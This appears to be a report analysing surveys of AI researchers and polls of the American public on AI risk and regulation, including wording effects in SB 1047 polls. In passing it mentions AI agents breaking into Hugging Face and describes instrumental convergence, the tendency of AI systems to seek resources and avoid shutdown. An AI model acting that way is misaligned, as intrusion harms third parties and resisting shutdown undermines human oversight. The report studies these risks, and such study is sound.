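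Estimates vary widely even among academics in one region. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60% to 80%, while others called it low and the evidence very weak. A third group said that too little was known to make an estimate. Averaging the estimates would leave this group out, although their answer may be the most defensible.

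Experts may also disagree because some of them don't know the arguments. Field's survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tested how familiar AI experts were with ideas from safety research ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe). 78% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the argument that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off.

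The 21% could mean that many experts would worry more if they read more, as safety advocates might argue, but some sceptics may not know the term because they looked at the field briefly and found it unconvincing. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher probabilities, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the risks. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving the arguments for concern to a random half of a sample and comparing the two halves' estimates afterwards.

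In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. One open question, "What worries you most about AI?", let respondents choose the subject. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team wrote that the answers were very different from the warnings about existential risk.

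The answers to the open question are compatible with the AI Impacts figures. A researcher can see a 10% chance of human extinction and still name disinformation first, because disinformation is already happening. Respondents to the open question named what came to mind first, whereas the probability question raised extinction directly. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 which scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents chose the spread of false information and 73% chose AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

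The London survey also had a low response rate, which Grace puts at 4%. She says that its organisers apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Grace runs the competing survey, but a low response rate is a problem whether the results are reassuring or alarming.

### From fear of a risk to support for a rule

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. The definition included research on existential risks, work on making models easier to understand, and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI. Because it was so broad, concern about extinction may have had little to do with many of the answers. Respondents could also want more research without supporting new laws. Some people who thought fears of extinction were overblown supported the 2015 open letter, which called for the same kind of research.

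Researchers were much less united about speed. The team asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future:

| Preferred change, 2023 | Somewhat | Much | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 29.9% | 4.8% | 34.7% |
| Faster | 22.8% | 15.6% | 38.4% |

The other 26.9% preferred the current speed. Slightly more people wanted faster progress than slower, although a large majority wanted more safety research. Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Only about a third wanted to slow down, even though this assumption removed the common objection that less careful competitors would pull ahead. The question did not specify how a government might bring the change about.

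A newer survey by the online publication Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, found more support for slowing down. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, and a quarter preferred the current pace. Opinion may well have changed after the Hugging Face attack and the public resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, but the two surveys can't measure that change because Cybernews asked about the most powerful models and AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general.

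The Cybernews sample is also so small that its margin of error would be almost 10 percentage points even if its organisers had drawn it at random. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that anyone who had published or contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning could qualify, even if the paper was not peer reviewed. That is a looser test than AI Impacts uses.

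Some older evidence suggests that fear of a catastrophe and support for regulation don't necessarily go together. In 2023 the news aggregator Improve the News reported in *Survey* that 36% of researchers feared AI could cause a "nuclear-level" catastrophe, while 41% believed AI should be regulated. The 41% figure is weak evidence because it is second-hand and comes without the question's wording. Researchers may have opposed regulating all AI, including harmless uses, but still accepted rules for the most dangerous systems.

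A researcher can also worry more about a regulation's effects than about the risk it addresses. Yann LeCun, who thinks warnings of an AI takeover are overblown, has called "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, TVW reports. He would presumably consider a licensing scheme harmful if it kept out small developers.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* went further than most surveys by asking experts how far developers, governments and others had an obligation to lead the work on each risk. Saying that governments should lead comes closer to supporting regulation than estimating a probability does, but it leaves open whether they should use audits, liability or a ban. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 of the experts also saw a 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years unless developers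 and governments added safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, so a sufficiently expensive cyberattack would count even if it killed nobody. This 10% is therefore not comparable to the 10% for extinction or disempowerment.

Researchers have answered questions about at least one specific rule, on the use of other people's work to train AI. In a survey described by Tech Brew (2025), 25% of people working in the AI industry would let companies train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics who study AI were more likely than the public to say that companies should need the creator's explicit permission. The rule has little to do with catastrophe, but the answers suggest that researchers' views on a law can depend on whether their own employer would have to obey it.

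## Polls of the public on AI regulation

In American polls that ask whether AI should be regulated more or less, people who want more regulation outnumber those who want less by at least three to one. Between 45% and 74% of respondents wanted more regulation in recent national polls by universities, news organisations and established polling firms. Support is higher still when a question asks people to weigh safety against speed, and far lower for proposals to stop AI development or ban AI.

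### More regulation in general

The research company SSRS interviewed 1,330 adult citizens for the Annenberg Public Policy Center between 17 February and 20 March 2026, mostly online and from a probability panel. The centre's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much".

Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 adults at random between 19 and 23 March. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI and 13% thought it was. Quinnipiac and Annenberg both used probability samples and their dates overlapped, so a change in public opinion is unlikely to explain the nine-point difference. The answer options are a more likely cause. Annenberg's respondents could choose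 "about the right amount", which sounds like a sensible middle position, and 26% did, whereas Quinnipiac offered no middle option.

Noble Predictive Insights found a lower figure when it polled 2,585 registered voters from 1 to 4 June for The Center Square, a news service. In that poll, 45% said there was too little regulation of AI, 23% about the right amount and 13% too much. The other 19% gave none of these answers, compared with about 1% in Annenberg's surveys. Among those who chose one of the three answers, 56% said "too little". The same calculation gives 69% for Annenberg's summer survey, so undecided voters explain only part of the gap. The rest may come from differences between the samples.

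Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation in October 2026 and 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project that also publishes advice on political messages, so its figures are worth checking against other polls, and this one is close to Annenberg's.

All the respondents in these polls were Americans, so the results can't be applied to other countries. In the European Union, where the AI Act already sets rules for the most capable models, someone who thinks regulators have done "about the right amount" may want far more regulation than the United States has.

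### Tests, standards and bans

Gallup asked about more specific arrangements in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 97% of adults wanted some rules for AI safety and security. 72% wanted independent experts to test AI before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to test its own. These figures add up to 157%, so people could choose more than one tester, and the 37% may include many who also wanted someone else to check the company's work.

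Another Quinnipiac University poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. It also found that 91% thought it important for the country to establish "guardrails" for AI. This is a weaker position than supporting a requirement, because someone could call guardrails important and be satisfied with voluntary promises.

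Support drops when the proposal is a ban. In early June 2026, the survey company Verasight asked 1,000 adults which of several ideas they would want policymakers to adopt. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* reports that 17.7% chose a strictly enforced ban on the use of AI and only 8.7% chose to do nothing. The long list probably lowered every percentage, since even the most popular idea, taxing AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend, reached only 39.9%. The 17.7% is also weak evidence of how many people would support pausing frontier AI development, because a pause would leave existing products alone, while a ban on use would take chatbots away from people who like them.

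### How fast AI should develop

The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Its respondents came from a probability panel and answered online or by phone. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About a quarter thought the pace was right.

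An earlier Fox News poll of registered voters had similar results. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 6 in 10 said the use of AI was moving too quickly, 3 in 10 that the pace was right and 6% that it was too slow. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, but people who welcome rapid progress could also say this.

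Someone can think AI is moving too fast without supporting a particular remedy. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll asked more directly about remedies, giving respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety was the choice of 30%, and 47% chose slowing down. Together, these groups made up more than three-quarters of respondents, but stopping had well under half the support that independent safety standards had in the same poll. Because the question was about what companies should do, some respondents may have wanted them to slow down without a law forcing them to.

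### Safety against speed, innovation and China

Pollsters often mention a drawback of regulation to see whether people still support it. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, 9% chose faster development, and 11% were unsure.

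Two Fox News polls have asked registered voters to choose between competing priorities for AI. In the first, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly conducted the second poll between 15 and 18 May 2026. They questioned 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file and reached by phone or text message. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80% gave priority to protecting the public interest and 19% to promoting innovation.

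All three results are close to 80%, although the questions offered different alternatives to caution. That suggests most people prefer caution when they have to choose. But the downsides of caution in these questions were abstract. Nobody told respondents that China would take the lead, or that a medical discovery would arrive five years later. Gallup's alternative also involved cutting rules on data security, which people may want to keep whatever they think about AI safety.

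Most people don't see safety and progress as opposites. In the same Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. AP-NORC had respondents rate each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this of protecting American workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Safety came out ahead here too, but "human control" is hard to oppose, and respondents may have pictured anything from a human pilot in a cockpit to a shutdown switch for a superintelligence.

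### Who should make the rules

Respondents are much less sure who should regulate AI. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states. The other 33% were not sure, compared with only 1% who were unsure whether the government had done enough. Some of the 33% may have wanted both to act, but that was not an answer choice.

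Results are more mixed when questions allow several answers. In Gallup's poll, 54% of respondents wanted the government to make rules for AI companies, 53% wanted companies to agree on shared rules, and only 16% would let each company write its own. In the May Fox News poll, 54% said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI regulation, 51% said the federal government should, and 39% said state governments should.

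In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so the 54% isn't evidence of trust in the industry. People can hold a company responsible because they don't trust it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, conducted from 7 to 15 October, that posed the choice more clearly. Nearly 7 in 10 said the US government should do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

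But Americans don't have much confidence in the government on AI either. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults between 13 and 15 May 2026, and two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure people used AI appropriately. In an AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

This may be why outside experts do so well. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts from outside government and the industry, 33% a new federal agency, and 21% each AI companies and an international organisation. Support for a federal agency can be much higher when the question is different. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The word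 "bipartisan" probably helped, and the agency had less competition than on Navigator's list.

Voters are also divided on whether the United States should work with other countries on AI. In the May Fox News poll, 51% favoured coordination and 49% preferred the United States to act independently. Gallup found much more support for cooperation, with 42% wanting to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a few close allies and 14% alone. But Gallup asked about developing the technology, not regulating it, and mentioned only friendly countries, whereas a treaty to limit frontier AI would have to include China.

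### Party, age and gender

Democrats want more regulation than Republicans do, though in almost every poll a majority of Republicans want it too. The gap is much wider on some questions than on others:

| Answer | Pollster | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
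| Government should do more, not leave it to companies | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| More regulation | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, 2025 | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Public interest before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |

The two smallest gaps between the parties are on the trade-off questions, where the alternative appealed to few people in either party. Some of the 22-point gap in Annenberg's survey may come from Democrats criticising a Republican government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found in February 2026 that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the parties' earlier positions. Criticism of the government can't explain the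 whole gap, because AP-NORC found an equally large one on a question that didn't mention the government.

AI is still less partisan than most issues. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better than President Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have, a gap of 65 points and the smallest of the eight. On immigration, inflation and the economy, the gap was 75 or 76 points. Cooperation with other countries on AI divides the parties more sharply than regulation does. In the May Fox News poll, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries and 6 in 10 Republicans wanted to act independently.

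Figures for independents are less reliable. Annenberg first reported that 72% of them thought the government had done too little, but later reported 61% for the same spring survey. The later figure includes people who didn't state a party, which probably accounts for the difference. Even with them included, the survey had only 162 independents, so the margin of error is about 10 points.

Age differences are harder to interpret because they point in opposite directions. In the May Fox News poll, 69% of voters under 30 called it urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over. The gap was wider on protecting the public interest before promoting innovation, which 66% of the younger group and 88% of the older group favored. But AP-NORC found more concern about the pace of AI among people under 30 than among those over 60. In Annenberg's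 summer survey, 74% of adults under 30 and 70% of those over 65 thought the government had done too little, a difference well within the margin of error for groups of that size.

Young people felt less urgency in the Fox News poll, but this doesn't seem to be because they like AI more. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Fox News interviewed only registered voters, and young people who register may differ from those who don't.

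Women are more worried about AI than men. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about it. Navigator found that 45% of women were anxious about AI and 21% were hopeful, while men were evenly split (34% anxious, 35% hopeful). Both questions measured feelings about AI rather than support for regulation.

Most people who use AI a lot also want more regulation, though the majority is smaller than among non-users. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. In the spring, 43% of the few people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country also said "too little".

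### Changes over time

Three of these pollsters have asked Americans the same question about regulation twice:

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Government not doing enough (Quinnipiac) | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 |
| Government has done too little (Annenberg) | 65%, February–March 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 |
| More regulation (Navigator) | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 |

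All three moved in the same direction, but only slightly. Quinnipiac's March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the earlier poll's margin was similar, the margin for the change between them would be 4 to 5 points, so the five-point rise is only just larger than chance could produce. The share who thought the government was doing enough fell by two points. The share with no opinion fell by three, so some of the rise may have come from people who previously had no opinion.

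Annenberg's comparison is better than most because the same 1,241 people answered both times. Among them, the share who said "too little" rose by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 7.1), so opinion may not have changed. The survey did detect a large rise in opposition to new data centres in people's own areas, from 49% to 61% over the same four months.

Annenberg's second survey ended on 19 July, just before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Navigator's later poll, taken after the incident and the warnings that followed, showed the largest rise of the three. The incident may have contributed, but Navigator's earlier figure dates from December, so the rise could have happened at any time in the ten months between its polls.

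### The Ipsos and Pew results, and what people mean by "AI"

Two well-known polls from 2025 seem to contradict each other. Ipsos found that 42% of Americans said products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, while 41% said they don't. Pew found that 50% were concerned about AI and 10% were excited.

Both results can be true because the two questions differ. Someone may find a translation app useful and still worry about what AI will do to their children's jobs. Ipsos also asked about "products and services", which encourages people to think as customers, while Pew asked people how they felt.

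In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults on 30 October 2025. 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked respondents what they had pictured when they answered. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, but others had thought of search engines, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic.

The bigger difference was between people who judged AI only by its effects on their own lives and people who also considered society. Of those who mentioned only personal effects, such as saving time, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. The other group, 36% of the sample, mentioned issues such as lost jobs, privacy or the power of large companies. Of this group, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. If Pew's question made more people think about society, that would help explain why its results were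 so much more negative.

Second Raven goes too far in concluding that people's answers depended entirely on what they were thinking about. Respondents explained themselves only after answering, and people who already disliked AI may have cited social harms to justify their view. The interviews also did not cover Pew's question, and when the Ipsos question was asked again, agreement led by 30 points, whereas Ipsos had found a near tie. A better test would randomly assign people to consider either themselves or society before answering.

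Polls that ask about AI's effects on both society and the respondent do find a difference, however. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but they were evenly divided on whether it was good or bad for them personally (50% to 49%). *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025 for the University of Wisconsin-Madison. About 49% thought AI would pose a high risk to society, and 24% thought the same for themselves. The share who expected benefits was almost the same for society and for themselves, at about 25%.

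Eom and colleagues first described AI to respondents so that they would have roughly the same thing in mind. The examples included self-driving cars, photo apps that recognise faces and services that recommend films. These are very different from the frontier AI that most safety bills cover, and a respondent who wants rules for them may have no view on testing whether models can help with bioweapons.

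The polls on regulation have the same problem, because most ask about "AI" in general. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effects in 13 areas, people were most pessimistic about privacy and data security (69% expected harm) and children's safety online (61%). Julie Durham, a 60-year-old Republican in Georgia, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that both the government and companies should be accountable for AI. She was scared of how much information ChatGPT had about her and where it might go, and a law like SB 1047 would not have addressed either concern.

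## How question wording and sponsors change the results

Two polls taken five weeks apart in the summer of 2024 put net support for California's SB 1047 (the percentage in favour minus the percentage against) at −18 and +37. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned the first. The AI Policy Institute, which supported it, wrote the second with one of the bill's critics. Voters are unlikely to have changed their minds that much in five weeks. Most of them probably knew little about the bill beyond what the pollsters told them, and the two pollsters described it very differently.

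### One bill, three descriptions

Rosenblatt reports the Chamber's poll in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). His firm, Bold Decision, surveyed 1,005 likely voters online from 9 to 12 August. The AI Policy Institute had surveyed 1,000 Californians a month earlier, and the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives the results. The joint poll surveyed 1,018 likely voters on 13 and 14 September, and the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* prints the poll's first question in full.

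| What the question said | Chamber, August | AI Policy Institute, July | Joint poll, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | "Small startup companies" | Companies that develop advanced AI | Developers of large AI models |
| Main duty | Implementing "orders from state bureaucrats" | Safety tests | Safety protocols, audits, certified compliance |
| New state body | A regulatory agency | None mentioned | A board |
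| Penalty | Tens of millions of dollars in fines | Liability for catastrophic harm after poor precautions | Lawsuits by the attorney general |
| Case for the bill | None | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Cyberattacks, biological weapons |
| Case against | Companies, jobs and investment would leave | Red tape, departures, harm to small and open-source developers | Power concentrated in a few companies, harm to open-source AI |
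| For and against | 28% to 46% | 59% to 20% | 62% to 25% |

Parts of the Chamber's description were accurate. The California Legislature's *Bill Text* from before the August amendments included a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. Fines could also have reached tens of millions of dollars. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the maximum depended on the cost of the computing power used to train a model.

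The question asked about fining a "small startup", but under the bill, a startup could be fined only if it spent over $100 million training a single model. A California Assembly committee noted that only the legislature could change this threshold. Developers' main duty was to write and follow their own safety plans, not to carry out officials' orders. The question also omitted the bill's purpose, so respondents decided whether to fine startups without being told of concerns about bioweapons.

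The preceding question made this worse. It cited an estimate that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, then asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. Eighty percent called it very or somewhat important. Respondents then read that SB 1047 might drive investment and jobs away.

A Chamber spokeswoman told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill. That defence is fair for the question's references to penalties and partly fair for the agency, but not for the startups or the bureaucrats. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called it a manipulative "push poll question". A push poll is a campaign message disguised as a survey and sent to as many voters as possible, and 1,005 interviews are too few to sway an election, so "leading question" would be more accurate. A Democratic strategist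 with no connection to the bill was surprised that such a question had produced only 46% opposition.

Rosenblatt claims in his summary that voters "express great concern" that laws such as SB 1047 may hamper innovation and cost jobs, but none of the five questions in his memo asked whether they believed this.

### The supporters' own polls

Supporters of SB 1047 also commissioned one-sided questions, though theirs were closer to the bill's text. In May 2024 the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which polled 800 people. Respondents read that companies would test the most powerful AI systems before release, and would have to add "reasonable safeguards" if a test showed that a system could shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. The question included no objections and didn't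 mention costs, and 77% supported the proposal. Support rose to 82% after the pollster told respondents more about its provisions.

Another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, had YouGov poll 1,136 registered voters in September using almost the same description. Its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) shows 78% in favour, 12% against and 10% unsure. The voters came from across the United States, so most were not Governor Newsom's constituents.

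YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, without a "not sure" option, and 80% said he should sign. The sponsor's headline was *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047*. Removing "not sure" had raised support by two points and opposition by eight, so the headline came from the question on which the bill had the smaller lead. If everyone else answered consistently, people who were unsure about the bill mostly wanted Newsom to reject it.

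The AI Policy Institute's July question included both sides' arguments, and the strategist who criticised the Chamber called it much fairer. It was still not perfectly balanced, because respondents heard that supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents accused them of "fear mongering", which sounds more like an insult than an argument.

The same respondents in that survey also answered differently depending on the action proposed. While 59% supported the bill, 52% said Newsom should sign it and 47% wanted their own legislators to vote for it. The share who were unsure rose from 22% on the first question to 34% and 38% on the other two.

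Some variation between the AI Policy Institute's polls has no obvious link to wording. In early August the institute found 65% in favour of the bill and 25% against. Since July, support had risen from 73% to 82% for the shutdown requirement, from 70% to 80% for liability, and from 74% to 83% for safety measures. A month of publicity or a different mix of people from the online panels could explain these rises. The American Prospect reported that a third poll by the institute, released in late August, found 70% support for the bill.

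In the early August poll, the institute also tested changes that Anthropic had proposed. It asked whether the bill should hold companies liable only after a catastrophe, which the poll described as Anthropic's position, or enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. Respondents chose the standards by 69% to 17%. Few people would choose to wait for a catastrophe, and the summary omits Anthropic's argument that its version would still encourage precautions. The institute nevertheless announced that Californians disagreed with Anthropic and told policymakers to heed the "undeniable public mandate".

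This use of polls serves the institute's stated core mission, "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI". An organisation with that mission can still ask fair questions, and the institute publishes its wording so that others can check. But a sponsor also decides what to test and which results to publicise, and readers usually can't tell whether it has withheld an unfavourable poll.

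The sponsors' polls also produced different but compatible results on whether California should regulate AI. The Chamber asked where policies for safe AI are "best addressed", and respondents preferred the federal level to the state level by 51% to 25%. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% wanted only federal rules. Someone can prefer a national law and still want a state law in its absence, but the Chamber's question had no option for that view.

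### What the joint poll settles

Dean Ball, who helped write the September poll, was then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and sceptical of regulating AI. The joint poll was meant to answer critics of the institute's earlier questions. It described the provisions opponents disliked, including the audits, the state board and the attorney general's lawsuits, and it presented Ball's side of the argument. Support for the bill still exceeded opposition by 37 points, with 53% of Republicans in favour, so the bill's lead didn't depend on letting its supporters control the wording.

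The joint poll can't show that the Chamber's objections would have failed. Respondents to the main question heard that SB 1047 might concentrate power and harm open-source AI, which are rather abstract worries to weigh against biological weapons. They did not hear that companies might leave the state and take jobs with them. The poll also doesn't show what voters thought before they heard the bill described. Ball's involvement could not correct any bias in the sample, which came from online panels.

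The bill's lead was smaller on two later questions. When asked which side's arguments they agreed with more, 54% of respondents chose the supporters and 28% the opponents. The pollsters then named supporters of the bill, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the Los Angeles Times and most of the state legislature. They also named critics, including former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco mayor London Breed, startups and investors. With these names given, the supporters' side led by 48% to 33%, with 19% unsure.

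The drop in the bill's lead from 37 points to 15 can't be attributed to endorsements alone, because the two questions differed in other ways. The first asked people whether they supported the bill, while the later one asked whom they agreed with and introduced new arguments, including that vague and burdensome rules would hurt small companies. The question about arguments alone, where the lead was 26 points, is a better comparison because its format was similar to the later question's.

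The results by party suggest that the names had some effect. Between those two questions, the supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 18 among Democrats, but only from 11 to 9 among Republicans. Pelosi and Breed are Democrats, so their opposition may have made Democratic voters doubtful. The new arguments could also have worked better on Democrats, and a pollster would need to show the names to only a random half of respondents to be sure.

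### YouGov's experiment on a pause

YouGov ran that kind of experiment in April 2023. On 3 April, soon after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) had asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In the question, YouGov told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". Of the respondents, 69% were in favour and 13% against. Critics suspected that citing only one side had influenced the answers.

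For a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens, from 7 to 11 April, YouGov randomly assigned each respondent one of three wordings:

| Wording | Support | Oppose | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pause alone, with no arguments | 57% | 22% | +35 |
| The original, citing technology leaders | 61% | 19% | +42 |
| The original plus critics' objections | 60% | 20% | +40 |

The critics in the last version said that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that has "enormous social and economic benefits". YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. But with about 333 people per version, the margin of error for the difference in support between any two versions would be over 7 points, even in a simple random sample. The experiment ruled out a swing as large as the one between the SB 1047 polls, but it could easily have missed an effect of 5 points.

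Support under the original wording fell from 69% in the first poll to 61% in the second. For the second poll, YouGov changed the order of the questions and surveyed citizens instead of all adults. The first poll was also closer to the letter's publication. These differences seem to have affected support at least as much as the changes in wording did.

### When wording matters

All three of YouGov's versions asked about the same six-month pause, which most people can form an opinion on without explanation. The extra sentences described who wanted the pause and why, but did not change the proposal. The SB 1047 pollsters had to explain a law with thresholds, safety plans and penalties to people who had mostly never read about it. Someone could consistently oppose the Chamber's version and support the institute's, because fining startups that disobey officials is a different policy from making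 large companies test for catastrophic risks.

Changing a question's wording doesn't always change support for a proposal, even when most people are unfamiliar with it. CPOR (2024), a polling centre at the University of Texas at San Antonio, surveyed the city's voters about six local ballot propositions. More than 7 in 10 were unfamiliar with them. The September poll used short descriptions, and the October poll used the exact ballot language. Support changed substantially on three propositions but hardly at all on the other three. CPOR attributed the changes to wording because few voters had heard from a campaign in the meantime, but it compared two separate polls rather than randomly assigned groups.

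The size of the wording effect on SB 1047 is also uncertain. Support was 31 points apart in the Chamber's and the institute's polls, but the wording was not the only difference between them. They polled different samples a month apart, the Chamber offered "neutral" as an answer where the institute offered "not sure", and only the Chamber asked about 11 million jobs first. No one can say how much each difference contributed to the gap. The wording is still the most likely main cause, because the institute's own polls, which also had different dates and samples, never differed by more than 11 points.

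### Later polls by interested parties

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, shortly before it launched its statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Respondents first read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, and answered questions about benefits as well as risks. This was sensible for such unfamiliar ideas, but it means the results reflect the views of people who had just read the institute's definitions.

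The 64% combines people who would allow superhuman AI under some conditions with people who would never allow it. Those who would allow it may also disagree about what counts as proof of safety. The institute reported the two groups separately for expert-level AI, where 40% wanted a halt until it was proven safe and 17% would never allow it.

The institute also says that just 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". The answer they chose was to develop the technology "as quickly as possible". Someone satisfied with how companies work today could have rejected that answer because it sounds more reckless than current practice.

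In two other results that are hard to reconcile, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% endorsed both positions. They may have wanted development to stop now and resume later under strict rules, or they may have agreed with whatever sounded cautious. The survey is good evidence that Americans want more caution, but weak evidence that they prefer a prohibition to strict regulation.

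The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll dealt with this problem by making people choose between mandatory standards and a temporary ban, and most preferred the standards. That comparison was fairly even, because each option came with a safety justification. The choice between standards and no regulation, in which 78% chose standards, was less balanced. The institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". But in the wording it published, the standards would keep people from using AI to create bioweapons and keep AI from evading human control, while the alternative put all responsibility for illegal activity on users and offered no benefit, such as faster innovation.

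Support was lower, but still above half, when the AI Policy Institute gave respondents arguments for both sides. A bill requiring safety tests before release had 71% support and 13% opposition. Shared international standards had 55% support and 26% opposition after respondents read that China might continue developing AI without restrictions. These figures are more useful than the 78% because supporters of regulation will have to answer such objections in a real debate.

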